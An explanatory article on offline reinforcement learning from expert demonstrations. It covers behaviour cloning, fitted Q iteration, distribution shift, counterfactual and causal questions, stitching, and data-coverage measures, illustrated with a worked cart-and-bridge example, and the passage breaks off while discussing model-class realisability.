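# Offline Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations: What-If Questions and Distribution Shift

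## Learning to act from a fixed record of expert behaviour

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a fixed record of past decisions and their results, without trying any actions itself. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program acts, receives a reward and adjusts its behaviour. This works well in board games and simulators but much less well in hospitals and on public roads, where a bad trial can hurt someone. Such settings often already have plenty of logs, though. When the logs come from someone skilled at the task, researchers call them expert demonstrations. These allow a simpler approach, behaviour cloning, which ignores the results and copies what the expert did.

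Either way, the record contains only what followed from the expert's own choices. A program making its own choices will sometimes depart from the expert's, deliberately or through small mistakes, and the record has no data on what happens then.

In a made-up example, a cart has to drive a 50-step route, and the record contains 100 runs by an expert driver. To keep the sums simple, each run gets its whole score at the end. Partway along, the road forks. The expert always takes the main road and scores 8. The other branch is a shortcut over a bridge, which scores 10 if the bridge holds and −100 if it does not. Nobody has ever driven the shortcut, so neither of those scores appears in the record. Of the 5,000 recorded steps, 100 are at the fork and none are on the bridge.

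### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical model for such problems is the Markov decision process. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial that papers from 2026 still cite for the standard formulation, write it as

$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T, d_0, r, \gamma).$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states (the cart's position, heading and speed) and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions (steering, braking, choosing a branch). $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ comes next after action $a$ in state $s$. $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states, $r(s,a)$ is the reward for a step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on the cart's earlier history. There is also a partially observed version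 for a learner that sees only some of the state.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy that produced the data is called the behaviour policy, $\pi_\beta$. For the cart, $\pi_\beta(\text{main road} \mid \text{fork}) = 1$.

To generate a run, draw a starting state, draw an action from the policy, let the world supply the next state, and repeat for $H$ steps. $H$ is the horizon, 50 here. The probability of a particular run $\tau$ is then

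$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The learner controls only the $\pi$ factors in that product. But each state depends on earlier actions, so changing the policy also changes which states occur later. This dependence causes much of the difficulty of the subject.

The return of a run is its total reward, with discounting if there is any, and the aim of reinforcement learning is a policy with the highest expected return:

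$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 50 steps away counts about 0.6 times as much as an immediate one. If runs never end, $\gamma$ must be below 1, or the sum of rewards may be infinite. The cart's route is short, so we can set $\gamma = 1$, which gives the expert's policy $J = 8$. If the bridge holds with probability $p$, a policy that takes the shortcut has an expected return of $10p - 100(1-p) = 110p - 100$. This is higher than the expert's return only when $p$ is above 108/110, or about 98.2%.

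That comparison concerns one choice at one place, and the Q-function expresses exactly this kind of quantity. It is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t'=t}^{H-1} \gamma^{t'-t}\, r(s_{t'}, a_{t'}) \,\Big|\, s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right].$$

(With a fixed horizon, this is exact only if the state includes the step number.) The action $a$ need not be one that $\pi$ would ever pick. So the expert's Q-function has a value for the main road, $Q(\text{fork}, \text{main}) = 8$, and one for the bridge, $110p - 100$, even though the expert never takes it.

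Q-values at neighbouring steps constrain each other. The value of an action is the reward it brings now plus the value of whatever comes next, a relation known as the Bellman equation:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T,\ a' \sim \pi}\left[Q^\pi(s',a')\right].$$

For the best possible policy, the average over $\pi$'s next action becomes a maximum over all next actions:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right].$$

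When the cart is one step before the fork, driving on is worth 0 now plus 8 later under the expert's policy. Under the best policy, it is worth the larger of 8 and $110p - 100$, where $p$ is the probability that the bridge holds. That is 8.9 if $p$ is 0.99, but 8 if $p$ is 0.95, because the main road is then the better choice. Replacing an average with a maximum makes the value depend on $p$, which nobody has measured.

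### Copying the actions, or using the rewards

Behaviour cloning needs none of this machinery. It receives pairs of a state and the action the expert took there, and fits a policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$ so that the expert's actions become as probable as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i).$$

For a continuous action such as a steering angle, one can instead minimise the squared difference between the policy's output and the expert's action. This is ordinary supervised learning, like labelling photographs. It doesn't use rewards or next states, so reversing the sign of every score in the cart's record would not change the clone.

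The name "behavioural cloning" goes back to Donald Michie. Urbančič and Bratko (1995), in *Vedenjsko kloniranje z metodami strojnega učenja*, credit him with proposing the method as a way to capture skills that people can demonstrate but struggle to describe. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, describe an early case from 1992 in which three people each flew the same plan 30 times in a flight simulator, producing about 90,000 logged events. A program turned the logs into decision trees, with a separate autopilot for each pilot because people fly the same plan in different ways. The autopilots flew very smoothly, apparently because pruning the trees had removed the pilots' stray corrections, but they could fail entirely in situations outside the range of the training data.

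Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) takes a richer record and a more ambitious goal. Each entry contains the state, the action, the reward and the next state,

$$\mathcal{D} = \{(s_i, a_i, r_i, s'_i)\}_{i=1}^{N},$$

and the task is to find a policy that makes $J(\pi)$ as large as possible using $\mathcal{D}$ alone. The score that counts is the one the policy earns when it actually runs, which may be higher than the expert's.

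Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, studied the problem in this form under an older name, "batch mode". Their algorithm, fitted Q iteration, turns it into a series of supervised problems. On the first pass, a regression model learns to predict the immediate reward from the state and action. Every later pass keeps the same inputs but replaces the target for each entry with

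$$r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}_{N-1}(s'_i, a'),$$

where $\hat{Q}_{N-1}$ is the model from the pass before. Each pass looks one step further ahead. On the cart's record, the first pass finds the 8 only at the last step of the route, and it takes 50 passes for that value to work its way back to the start. Training an estimate on a target that contains another estimate, as this does, is bootstrapping.

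Ernst and colleagues made no particular assumption about how the entries in the record arose, so an expert's record is one of many possible inputs. It is a narrow one because a good driver, for example, repeats the same good choices.

Levine and colleagues chose the term "offline" in their 2020 tutorial because "off-policy" and "batch" were ambiguous. "Off-policy" describes any method that can learn from data produced by a different policy, including many that keep collecting data as they learn. "Batch" can also describe a program that processes one batch, updates, and then collects another. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis, adopts "offline" and repeats much of this reasoning. *Offline Behavioral Data Selection* (2025) counts behaviour cloning as a special offline RL algorithm, whereas the 2020 tutorial treats the two separately. Separate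 names are more useful here because offline RL optimises reward and behaviour cloning does not use it.

Both lack the ability to check. Levine and colleagues point out that Q-learning, a standard online method, becomes an offline method if you fill its memory with the record and set the number of new steps it collects to zero. This change matters if the program overrates the bridge. Online, it drives across, sooner or later the bridge gives way, a −100 enters the data and the estimate falls. Offline, it collects no new data, so the overestimate stays. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a trade-off between the harm online learning can do because it explores and the harm offline learning can do because it cannot verify its extrapolations. If the bridge holds 95% of the time, an average of one crossing in twenty loses 100 points, and in medicine nobody would let a half-trained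 policy treat patients to see what happens.

In the classical version of the problem, learning ends when the policy goes into use. But Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that developers of language models and robots now routinely follow offline training with further learning from experience. Until the policy gains that experience, it can learn only from the record.

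### Two places where the record and the policy part company

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the cases it encounters or has to evaluate. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a common definition for offline RL: a mismatch between what the learned policy visits and what the dataset contains. This definition is accurate but combines two problems, one that arises when the policy is in use and one that arises during training.

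The clone can fail in use because it reaches states the expert never visited. Let $d^{\pi}(s)$ be how often policy $\pi$ visits state $s$. Training keeps the clone's mistakes rare on average over the expert's states, $d^{\pi_\beta}$, but when the clone $\pi$ is driving, its states come from $d^{\pi}$. If the cart takes a bend slightly wide and puts a wheel on the verge, none of the 5,000 recorded steps shows how to steer back, because the expert never did that. Small copying errors can therefore grow over the rest of the run.

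In the 1980s, Dean Pomerleau built ALVINN, a small neural network at Carnegie Mellon University that steered a converted van from camera and laser images. He first trained it on 1,200 simulated road pictures because it was hard to collect enough varied real ones. Pomerleau (1989) was already considering training on real images while a person drove, but warned that accurate driving would not be enough, because the network would also need examples of getting back to the centre of the road after a mistake, and a good driver supplies very few of these.

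*Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, a follow-up paper by Pomerleau, gives his answer. For each camera image, software made 14 extra copies, shifted by up to 1.25 metres and rotated by up to 6 degrees, as if the van were somewhere else on the road. Each copy was paired with a corrected steering direction that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for. After about five minutes of watching a person drive at 4 miles per hour, the network could steer the van at up to 20 miles per hour. The method worked because Pomerleau knew the camera's exact position relative to the ground and had a simple rule for how a driver would correct an offset, neither of which was in the record. But the network could still fail in situations the extra copies did not cover. On one poorly defined dirt road, it learned to rely on a ditch along the right-hand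 side, and when the van drove the same road the other way, with the ditch on its left, it swerved from side to side.

An offline RL policy can also reach unfamiliar states once it starts driving, but offline RL has a second problem, with unfamiliar actions, that arises during training. Levine and colleagues point out that standard value-based methods evaluate the Q-function during training only at states from the record, so unfamiliar states do no harm at that stage. However, computing the target in the Bellman equation requires a value for whatever action the new policy would take next, and the expert may never have taken that action.

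At the fork, the training target uses the higher of the two branches' estimated values. The recorded runs support a value of 8 for the main road. They contain no data on the bridge, but the regression model still produces an estimate for it. If that estimate is 7, it changes nothing at this point in training. If it is 12, then 12 becomes the target for the step before the fork, later passes spread the error back towards the start of the route, and the finished policy turns onto the bridge. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey, notes that value estimates for such unfamiliar actions can be arbitrarily optimistic. This is called extrapolation error, and recording more runs on the main road would not fix it. Behaviour cloning avoids this problem because it does not estimate action values.

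## What-if questions and the three ways an action sequence can be missing

To estimate the value of crossing the bridge, the learner must ask what would happen if it did something the expert never did. Levine and colleagues put such questions at the centre of the field, writing that "offline reinforcement learning is about making and answering counterfactual queries". They reason that always doing what the expert did earns only what the expert earned, so a better policy must act differently somewhere. To find where, the learner has to estimate the results of actions the expert did not take at that point. Supervised learning normally avoids this problem because it assumes test cases come from the same distribution as the training data.

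Levine and colleagues use "counterfactual" informally for any "what if" question. Causal theory uses the word more narrowly, and the difference matters because answering some counterfactual questions requires much more than a record of states, actions and rewards.

### Four levels of question

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of modern causal theory, sorts questions into three layers. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) call the activities for these layers seeing, doing and imagining, and illustrate the last two with a car. "What if I brake hard, will my vehicle avoid an accident?" belongs to doing. "Was it the hard brake that prevented the accident?" belongs to imagining, the counterfactual layer, because it concerns a trip that has already ended safely. They describe working out the effects of actions as typical of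 reinforcement learning, which puts most of the field in the middle layer, doing.

In *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, Schulte and Poupart (2024) split the top layer in two, giving four levels. Their example is a hockey player choosing between a shot and a pass.

| Level | Formula | The player's question |
|---|---|---|
| Association | $P(R \mid S, A)$ | How often do shots lead to goals? |
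| Intervention | $P(R \mid S, do(A))$ | Will I score if I shoot now? |
| What-if | $P(R_A \mid S, B)$ | I passed. What if I had shot? |
| Hindsight | $P(R_A \mid S, B, R')$ | I passed and we didn't score. What if I had shot? |

Here $do(A)$ means setting the action to $A$ from outside, regardless of what the player would have chosen. $R_A$ is the reward that action $A$ would have brought, $B$ is the action the player actually took, and $R'$ is the reward that followed.

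In Schulte and Poupart's simplified game, a fit player close to the goal scores with a shot exactly when the goalkeeper is unfit, and the goalkeeper is unfit with probability 1/2. So half of such shots go in, and a shot taken now has a 1/2 chance of scoring. If the player passed and we don't know what happened next, the chance that a shot would have scored is still 1/2, because we learn nothing about the goalkeeper from the pass. But if we know the team scored a moment after the pass, the goalkeeper must have been unfit, so the hindsight probability that a shot would have scored is 1.

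Schulte and Poupart prove that the association, intervention and what-if answers agree whenever the learner can see every factor that influenced both the action and its result. A hidden injury could make the answers differ. A Markov decision process with a fully recorded state meets this condition, because nothing outside the state influenced both the expert's choice and the outcome.

This mostly settles the argument over the word "counterfactual". *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) puts even what-if questions in Pearl's top layer, because they concern one action in cases where someone took another. By that standard, Levine and colleagues' queries can be counterfactual in form, but we need only intervention probabilities to answer them. For example, we could ask what run 37 would have scored if it had taken the bridge, without using anything that happened after the fork. The expected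 score is the same as for taking the bridge on the next run, $110p - 100$, where $p$ is the probability that the bridge holds.

Ordinary offline RL doesn't need hindsight about particular past runs, because its objective $J(\pi)$ is an average over future runs. A gust of wind that spoiled run 37, for example, won't reliably recur at the same moment when the new policy drives. The Bellman equation likewise averages over every next state that could follow an action, so it doesn't require knowing which one would have followed in a particular run.

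Confusing the two has practical consequences. Driving world models are neural networks that generate video of what a car's camera would see after a given manoeuvre, and some developers describe them as counterfactual. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested two of them on 186 cases in a driving simulator, where they could replay the same traffic with a different manoeuvre. In a typical case, a car pulls out of a side street, and the model must predict what the camera would have recorded had the driver accelerated. The models received the video up to the change of manoeuvre but not the later frames showing the other car. On a scale where 0 matches a replay without the event and 1 matches the true replay, they scored between 0.24 and 0.38 overall. When the researchers moved the recorded evidence into the new camera view and had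 the same models fill in the rest, the scores rose to between 0.64 and 0.70. Leaving out the car is a serious fault if an investigator wants to reconstruct one accident, but it matters less for training a policy, which needs a fair sample of possible futures.

### Why hindsight needs a causal model

Suppose two drugs each cure half of all patients. One patient took drug A and did not recover. Would drug B have worked?

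In one possible world, the same half of patients respond to both drugs, so B would not have cured a patient whom A failed to cure. In another, every patient responds to exactly one of the drugs, so B would have cured that patient. In either world, a trial of any size that gives each patient one drug will find a 50% cure rate for both drugs. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) points out more generally that researchers cannot rerun an experiment on treated patients to see how they would have done untreated.

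To get an answer, one has to add an assumption about how luck carries over from one action to the other. A structural causal model does this by splitting each transition into a fixed function and a hidden random input:

$$S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t, U_t).$$

The calculation has three steps: finding which values of $U_t$ are consistent with what happened, replacing the action, and running $f$ again with those same values. In the example, $U$ is the patient's type, and the two worlds have different functions $f$ that produce identical trial results.

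Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show that the problem remains even when every transition probability is known exactly. In their example, action $a$ leads to states 1 to 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and action $a'$ with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. One way to simulate either action is to divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments of those lengths and draw a random point. Suppose $a$ led to state 2. With the segments in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the point was between 0.25 and 0.5, which is the segment for state 3 under $a'$. If states 3 and 4 swap places, the same range falls within the segment for state 4. Both orders fit all possible data, but $a'$ would certainly have led to state 3 under the first order and to state 4 under the second.

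State 3 is an odd answer, because switching to $a'$ makes it less likely while leaving state 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag therefore propose a condition called counterfactual stability: the outcome should change to another state only if the new action raises that state's probability relative to that of the observed one. Their Gumbel-max model satisfies it:

$$S_{t+1} = \arg\max_{s}\left\{\log T(s \mid S_t, A_t) + G_{s,t}\right\}.$$

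Each $G_{s,t}$ is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail. Adding this noise to the log-probabilities and picking the state with the largest total reproduces the transition probabilities exactly. To answer a hindsight question, one keeps only the noise consistent with the observed outcome and changes the action. In the four-state example, this gives a third answer, with about a 77% chance of still reaching state 2 and a 23% chance of reaching state 4.

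Gumbel-max is a reasonable convention, but data cannot confirm it. In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) calculate the range of answers across every causal model that fits a given decision process. One transition in their small example has an ordinary probability of 0.4, but its hindsight probability can be anything from 0 to 1. Gumbel-max gives 0.35. The range narrows to exactly 0.4 if we assume stability and also assume that an outcome which could have happened but didn't should not become more likely in hindsight. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) extends such bounds to cases where the transition probabilities are uncertain.

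Some reinforcement learning methods do use hindsight. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (2018) infers the hidden circumstances of recorded runs and tests new policies in those same circumstances. Oberst and Sontag use it to identify patients for whom a proposed treatment policy would probably have changed the outcome, so that doctors can review those cases. They also prove that averaging the hindsight returns over all the runs the old policy might produce gives the new policy's ordinary expected return, $J(\pi)$. The choice of causal model therefore affects conclusions about single runs but not $J(\pi)$. In the drug example, half the patients recover if everyone takes A. If everyone had taken B instead, the same half would have recovered under one causal model and the opposite half under the other.

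The observed run can also stop influencing the imagined one. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally and colleagues, 2024) shows that this happens under Gumbel-max when none of the imagined run's possible next states could have followed the real step at that time. The hindsight probabilities then equal the ordinary ones.

### Most sequences are missing, and that is not the problem

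If there are $A$ possible actions at each of $H$ steps, there are $A^H$ action sequences. With two actions and the cart's 50 steps, that is $2^{50}$, or about 1.1 quadrillion, while the cart's record has only 100 runs. Recording every sequence at one run per second would take about 36 million years.

Nobody has to try every sequence, because in a Markov decision process a sequence's value depends on where each action leads from each state and what reward it brings. A world with 50 states and two actions has only 100 state-action pairs. If the 5,000 recorded steps were spread evenly, each pair would have 50 examples, enough to roughly estimate the value of any of the quadrillion sequences. The real obstacle is pairs with no examples. An expert who always takes the same action in each state might leave 100 examples of each of half the pairs and none of the other half.

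A sequence can therefore be missing in three ways. Its steps may all appear in the record but never in that order, it may include an untried action in a familiar state, or it may pass through a state that nobody recorded.

### Familiar steps in a new order

Take a different map with a north gate, a south gate and a crossroads, where every action has a predictable result. Three drivers with different habits leave one run each:

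- From the north gate, the first drives to the crossroads, turns left and gets stuck, scoring 0.
- The second parks at the north gate straight away, scoring 3.
- The third drives from the south gate to the crossroads and turns right, scoring 10.

Nobody has driven from the north gate and turned right, but fitted Q iteration, which builds up values one step at a time, can still find this route. At the crossroads, turning right is worth 10 and turning left is worth 0. Driving there from the north gate is worth $\max(10, 0) = 10$, compared with 3 for parking. The resulting policy scores 10 from a gate where no recorded run scored more than 3. Researchers call this stitching. *NEEDLEWORK* (2026) gives a robot example in which one laundry-folding demonstration has well-folded sleeves and another has a clean bottom fold. Joining the two well would beat both.

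Stitching works here because of the Markov property. The result of turning right depends only on being at the crossroads, so the southern driver's experience also applies to a cart from the north. The learner has seen every transition in the new route, though not all in the same run.

Methods that imitate whole runs can miss such routes. For example, return-conditioned supervised learning trains a policy to predict the action from the state and the return the run went on to earn, then gives the policy a high return as its target. At the north gate, the best return in the data is 3, which comes from parking, so the data contains no example of earning 10 from there. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) gives a two-step example in which standard versions of the method fail even with unlimited data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026),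 a textbook, describes the same weakness in the Decision Transformer, a well-known sequence model of this type, but adds that the model is not weak in general.

In practice, runs rarely meet at exactly the same state. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, compare an ant on a sheet of paper, whose path often crosses itself, with a fly in a room, whose path hardly ever does. When paths rarely cross, a learner must treat nearby states as similar, so stitching depends on generalisation as well as bootstrapping. They trained programs to move boxes around a grid and tested them on combinations of start and goal absent from training. Programs that learned from complete returns, without bootstrapping, could also stitch. Bootstrapping helped somewhat, but a larger network helped much more. Stitching became unreliable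 as the number of boxes grew, partly because a program could leave one box halfway while moving another, creating an arrangement it had never seen in training. The programs collected their own data, so these results are only indirect evidence about learning from fixed records.

A more basic failure occurs when the recorded state leaves out something important. Suppose the southern driver passed a charging point, and a cart arriving from the north has too little battery left to finish the right-hand road. If the record lists only position, both carts appear to be in the same state at the crossroads, and the learner wrongly gives the northern route a value of 10. If the record also includes battery level, "crossroads, nearly empty" is a separate state in which nobody has turned right, so the northern route can't be pieced together from recorded steps.

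If no sensor measures the battery, the policy can use the whole history of observations, which shows whether the cart passed the charging point. But complete histories almost never repeat, so there are few places to join runs. *Offline RL with Observation Histories* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2023) proves that, for a standard cautious algorithm, the worst-case guarantee then depends on the number of possible histories. That number grows exponentially with the horizon, so the $A^H$ kind of counting is a real obstacle here. The paper's remedy is to learn a short summary of the history that keeps only what matters for choosing actions. In this example, the summary would only need to record whether the cart has charged.

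### An untried action, or an unfamiliar state

In the original cart example, crossing the bridge is an untried action in a familiar state. The bridge might hold 99% of the time, which would make crossing worth 8.9, or 50% of the time, which would make it worth −45. Because the expert never crosses, the 100 runs would be the same in either case, so no analysis of them can show which is true. Only outside information would help, such as an engineer's report or data on similar bridges. The learner does have a known alternative, the main road, which scores 8.

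That alternative is not available in an unfamiliar state. Suppose the cart is pushed onto the verge by a kind of gust that never occurred in the recorded runs. The cart can steer back gently or sharply. On firm ground, gentle steering rescues the run for a score of 8, and sharp steering tips the cart over for a score of −20. On loose gravel, the results are reversed. If the two surfaces are equally likely and look the same, either choice has an expected score of −6.

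A single route can combine these gaps. Turning onto the bridge is an untried action, and every state on the far bank is unfamiliar, so a learner would need to know about both the crossing and the road beyond it.

### Why one consistent expert leaves little to stitch

The north-gate example depended on the drivers doing different things at the crossroads. A single expert with a fixed rule always takes the same action in a given state, so each recorded state has only one recorded action. A policy that uses only recorded state-action pairs must therefore choose as the expert did. From the same starting states, it behaves exactly like the expert and has the same expected return.

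This is still true when chance affects the runs. Wind might make two runs reach the same bend by different paths, but the expert steers the same way both times. Combining the runs can improve the estimate of how well the expert does from that bend, but it doesn't reveal a better action.

The learner has more to combine when the expert has several jobs. A driver with deliveries to different addresses turns left at the crossroads on some days and right on others. Levine and colleagues imagine a cooking robot that has made one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers, and can combine parts of both to make an onion and carrot soup. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024) treats stitching as this kind of recombination, in which the learner is given a state and a goal that never appeared together in training. It finds that policies trained by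 plain supervised learning don't do this reliably, even with very large datasets, but adding artificially recombined examples helps.

The original cart has only one job and one route. Stitching its 100 runs together cannot produce a policy that scores above 8, so only the bridge could improve the score, and there is no data for it.

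## Which what-if questions the data can answer

The conclusion that the cart's record cannot show whether the bridge holds rests on four premises:

1. Two worlds are possible, one in which the bridge always holds and one in which it always fails.
2. The worlds differ only in what happens after a cart turns onto the bridge.
3. The expert never makes that turn.
4. The learner has nothing to go on except the record.

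The probability of a run is a product of the expert's choices and the world's responses. Any run over the bridge contains the factor $\pi_\beta(\text{bridge} \mid \text{fork}) = 0$, so it has probability 0 in both worlds. Every other run contains only factors that the two worlds share. So for any possible record $\mathcal{D}$,

$$P_{\text{holds}}(\mathcal{D}) = P_{\text{fails}}(\mathcal{D}).$$

An algorithm computes a policy from a record, possibly using random numbers, so if the records have the same distribution in both worlds, the policies do too. Suppose the resulting policy takes the bridge with probability $q$. Its average score is $2(1-q)$ below the best possible in the world where the bridge holds, and $108q$ below in the world where it fails. No value of $q$ makes both shortfalls zero. The worst-case shortfall is smallest at $q = 1/55$, where it is about 1.96 in both worlds. These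 shortfalls don't depend on the number of runs, so recording more runs would not help. The learner can still match the expert by always taking the main road.

### What an assumption about generalisation buys

To answer more what-if questions, the learner has to give up a premise. An assumption about generalisation removes the first premise, because it rules out some worlds that had seemed possible.

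A known model can rule out worlds directly. For example, an engineering formula that puts the bridge's load limit well above the cart's weight rules out the world where the bridge fails. Smoothness, the assumption that similar actions have similar values, also rules out worlds, but sometimes the wrong ones. If the learner assumes that the two branches differ in value by at most 1, the bridge must be worth between 7 and 9, which excludes both of the worlds above. Prior knowledge keeps both worlds but assigns them weights, so the learner can maximise an average instead of guarding against the worst case. If the world where the bridge holds has a weight of 99%, the learner should cross.

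If the assumption wrongly rules out the failing world, the loss is 108 points on every run, compared with 2 if it wrongly rules out the other world. The record fits both worlds equally well, so neither mistake can be detected from it.

Any regression model makes an assumption of this kind, stated or not. A linear model, for instance, computes the value of an action as a weighted sum of known features, such as a road's length and slope. If the recorded roads vary enough in both, the data determine both weights, and therefore the value of a road nobody has driven. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) shows that, under a further condition explained below, the data need only cover the feature directions a new policy uses, even if they contain none of its state-action pairs. But if the bridge's strength is not among the features, the model will give the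 bridge the same value as an ordinary road of that length and slope.

### Three obstacles, one of which more data can cure

The bridge is a case of no support because the expert takes that action with probability zero. Two other obstacles produce similar-looking errors but have different remedies.

One obstacle is having too few samples. Suppose the expert does take the bridge, in 1% of runs. The action is now in the support, but 100 runs still have a 37% chance of containing no crossing. A single safe crossing would also be weak evidence. Crossing is worthwhile only if the bridge holds more than 98.2% of the time, and ruling out a lower figure with 95% confidence takes 164 crossings without a collapse. At one crossing per 100 runs, that means about 16,400 runs.

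A learner that ignores how little evidence it has for each action can do badly even with excellent data. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) consider a single choice where one action always gives a reward of 0.5 and the others give 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If one of those other actions appears once in the data and happens to give 1, it has the highest average reward. They prove that for any dataset size of 500 or more samples, there is a problem of this general kind where the best action makes up over 90% of the data, but choosing the action with the highest average still gives an expected reward nearly 0.3 below the best action's.

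The other obstacle is a model class that is too weak. If value peaks at a middle steering angle and the model can only fit straight lines, more data will improve the estimate of the best straight line but won't let the model represent the peak.

More runs from the same expert therefore fix only the shortage of samples. If support is missing, the learner needs a different source of data or an additional assumption. If the class is too weak, the learner needs a better one, which is harder to choose than in ordinary supervised learning.

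### Measuring coverage

Support is a yes-or-no matter, whereas coverage comes in degrees. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its steps that policy $\pi$ spends on a state-action pair, and $\mu(s,a)$ the pair's share of the data. Rashidinejad and colleagues define

$$C^\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}, \qquad C^* = C^{\pi^*},$$

where $\pi^*$ is an optimal policy. Pairs that the policy never visits count as 0, and a pair that it visits but the data lack makes the ratio infinite. $C^*$ is the concentrability coefficient. Single-policy coverage means that $C^*$ is finite. All-policy coverage is the much stronger demand that $\max_\pi C^\pi$ be finite, so that the data cover whatever any policy might do.

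In a simplified two-step version of the route, the cart chooses a branch and then drives along it. The table gives each state-action pair's share of the steps in three datasets. In the mixed dataset, 80% of runs take the main road and 20% take the bridge.

| | Expert only | Mixed | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork, choose main road | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Main road, drive on | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
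| Fork, choose bridge | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Bridge, drive on | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| $C^*$ if the main road is best | 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| $C^*$ if the bridge is best | ∞ | 5 | 2 |

The best policy spends half its steps on each of its two pairs. In the mixed dataset, $C^*$ is therefore 0.50/0.40 = 1.25 if the main road is best and 0.50/0.10 = 5 if the bridge is best. No policy can spend more than half its steps on any one pair, so the bottom row also gives the all-policy coefficient.

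The first column restates the two-worlds argument. The same record has $C^* = 1$ in one world and $C^* = \infty$ in the other, and the learner cannot tell which world it is in. Papers that describe expert data as the case $C^* = 1$ assume that the expert is optimal.

Rashidinejad and colleagues use $C^*$ to place datasets on a spectrum. Data from an optimal expert alone have $C^* = 1$, and plain copying works well on them. $C^*$ rises as data from other behaviour are added. Uniform data, which suit standard value-based methods, are at the far end. Their $C^*$ is at most one divided by the smallest share of any state-action pair, which can be large. With 1,000 pairs in equal shares, for example, a best policy that spends half its time on one of them gives $C^* = 500$. Most samples in uniform data show things the best policy never does, but collecting them doesn't require knowing the best policy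 beforehand.

How much coverage a learner needs depends on its method. A method that picks the policy with the highest estimated value needs all-policy coverage, since any badly sampled policy could get the highest estimate by luck. Pessimistic methods, which score a policy by a low estimate of its value, can learn with single-policy coverage. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, call single-policy coverage arguably the weakest assumption under which one can learn the optimal value accurately. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) extends guarantees under single-policy coverage to a class of one-step problems with a penalty for deviating from a reference policy, where earlier analyses required all-policy coverage.

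The difference matters because all-policy coverage may be impossible to achieve. Jiang and Xie give the example of a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to its own state. However the data are distributed, some policy has a coefficient of at least $A^H$, where $A$ is the number of actions and $H$ is the number of steps. With two actions and 50 steps, this bound is about a quadrillion, the same as the earlier count of action sequences, because the tree has no shared states to reduce it.

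For problems small enough to list every state, $C^*$ largely determines how much data is needed. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound on this amount in terms of $C^*$, and model-based methods match the bound up to logarithmic factors.

### Why a good model class is not enough

A robot that sees the road through a camera almost never gets the same image twice, so it has to rely on a class $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate value functions, such as those a neural network can represent with different weights. Realisability means that $\mathcal{F}$ contains the true value function. Supervised learning needs only a realisable class of modest size and well-spread data, but these may not be enough for offline reinforcement learning.

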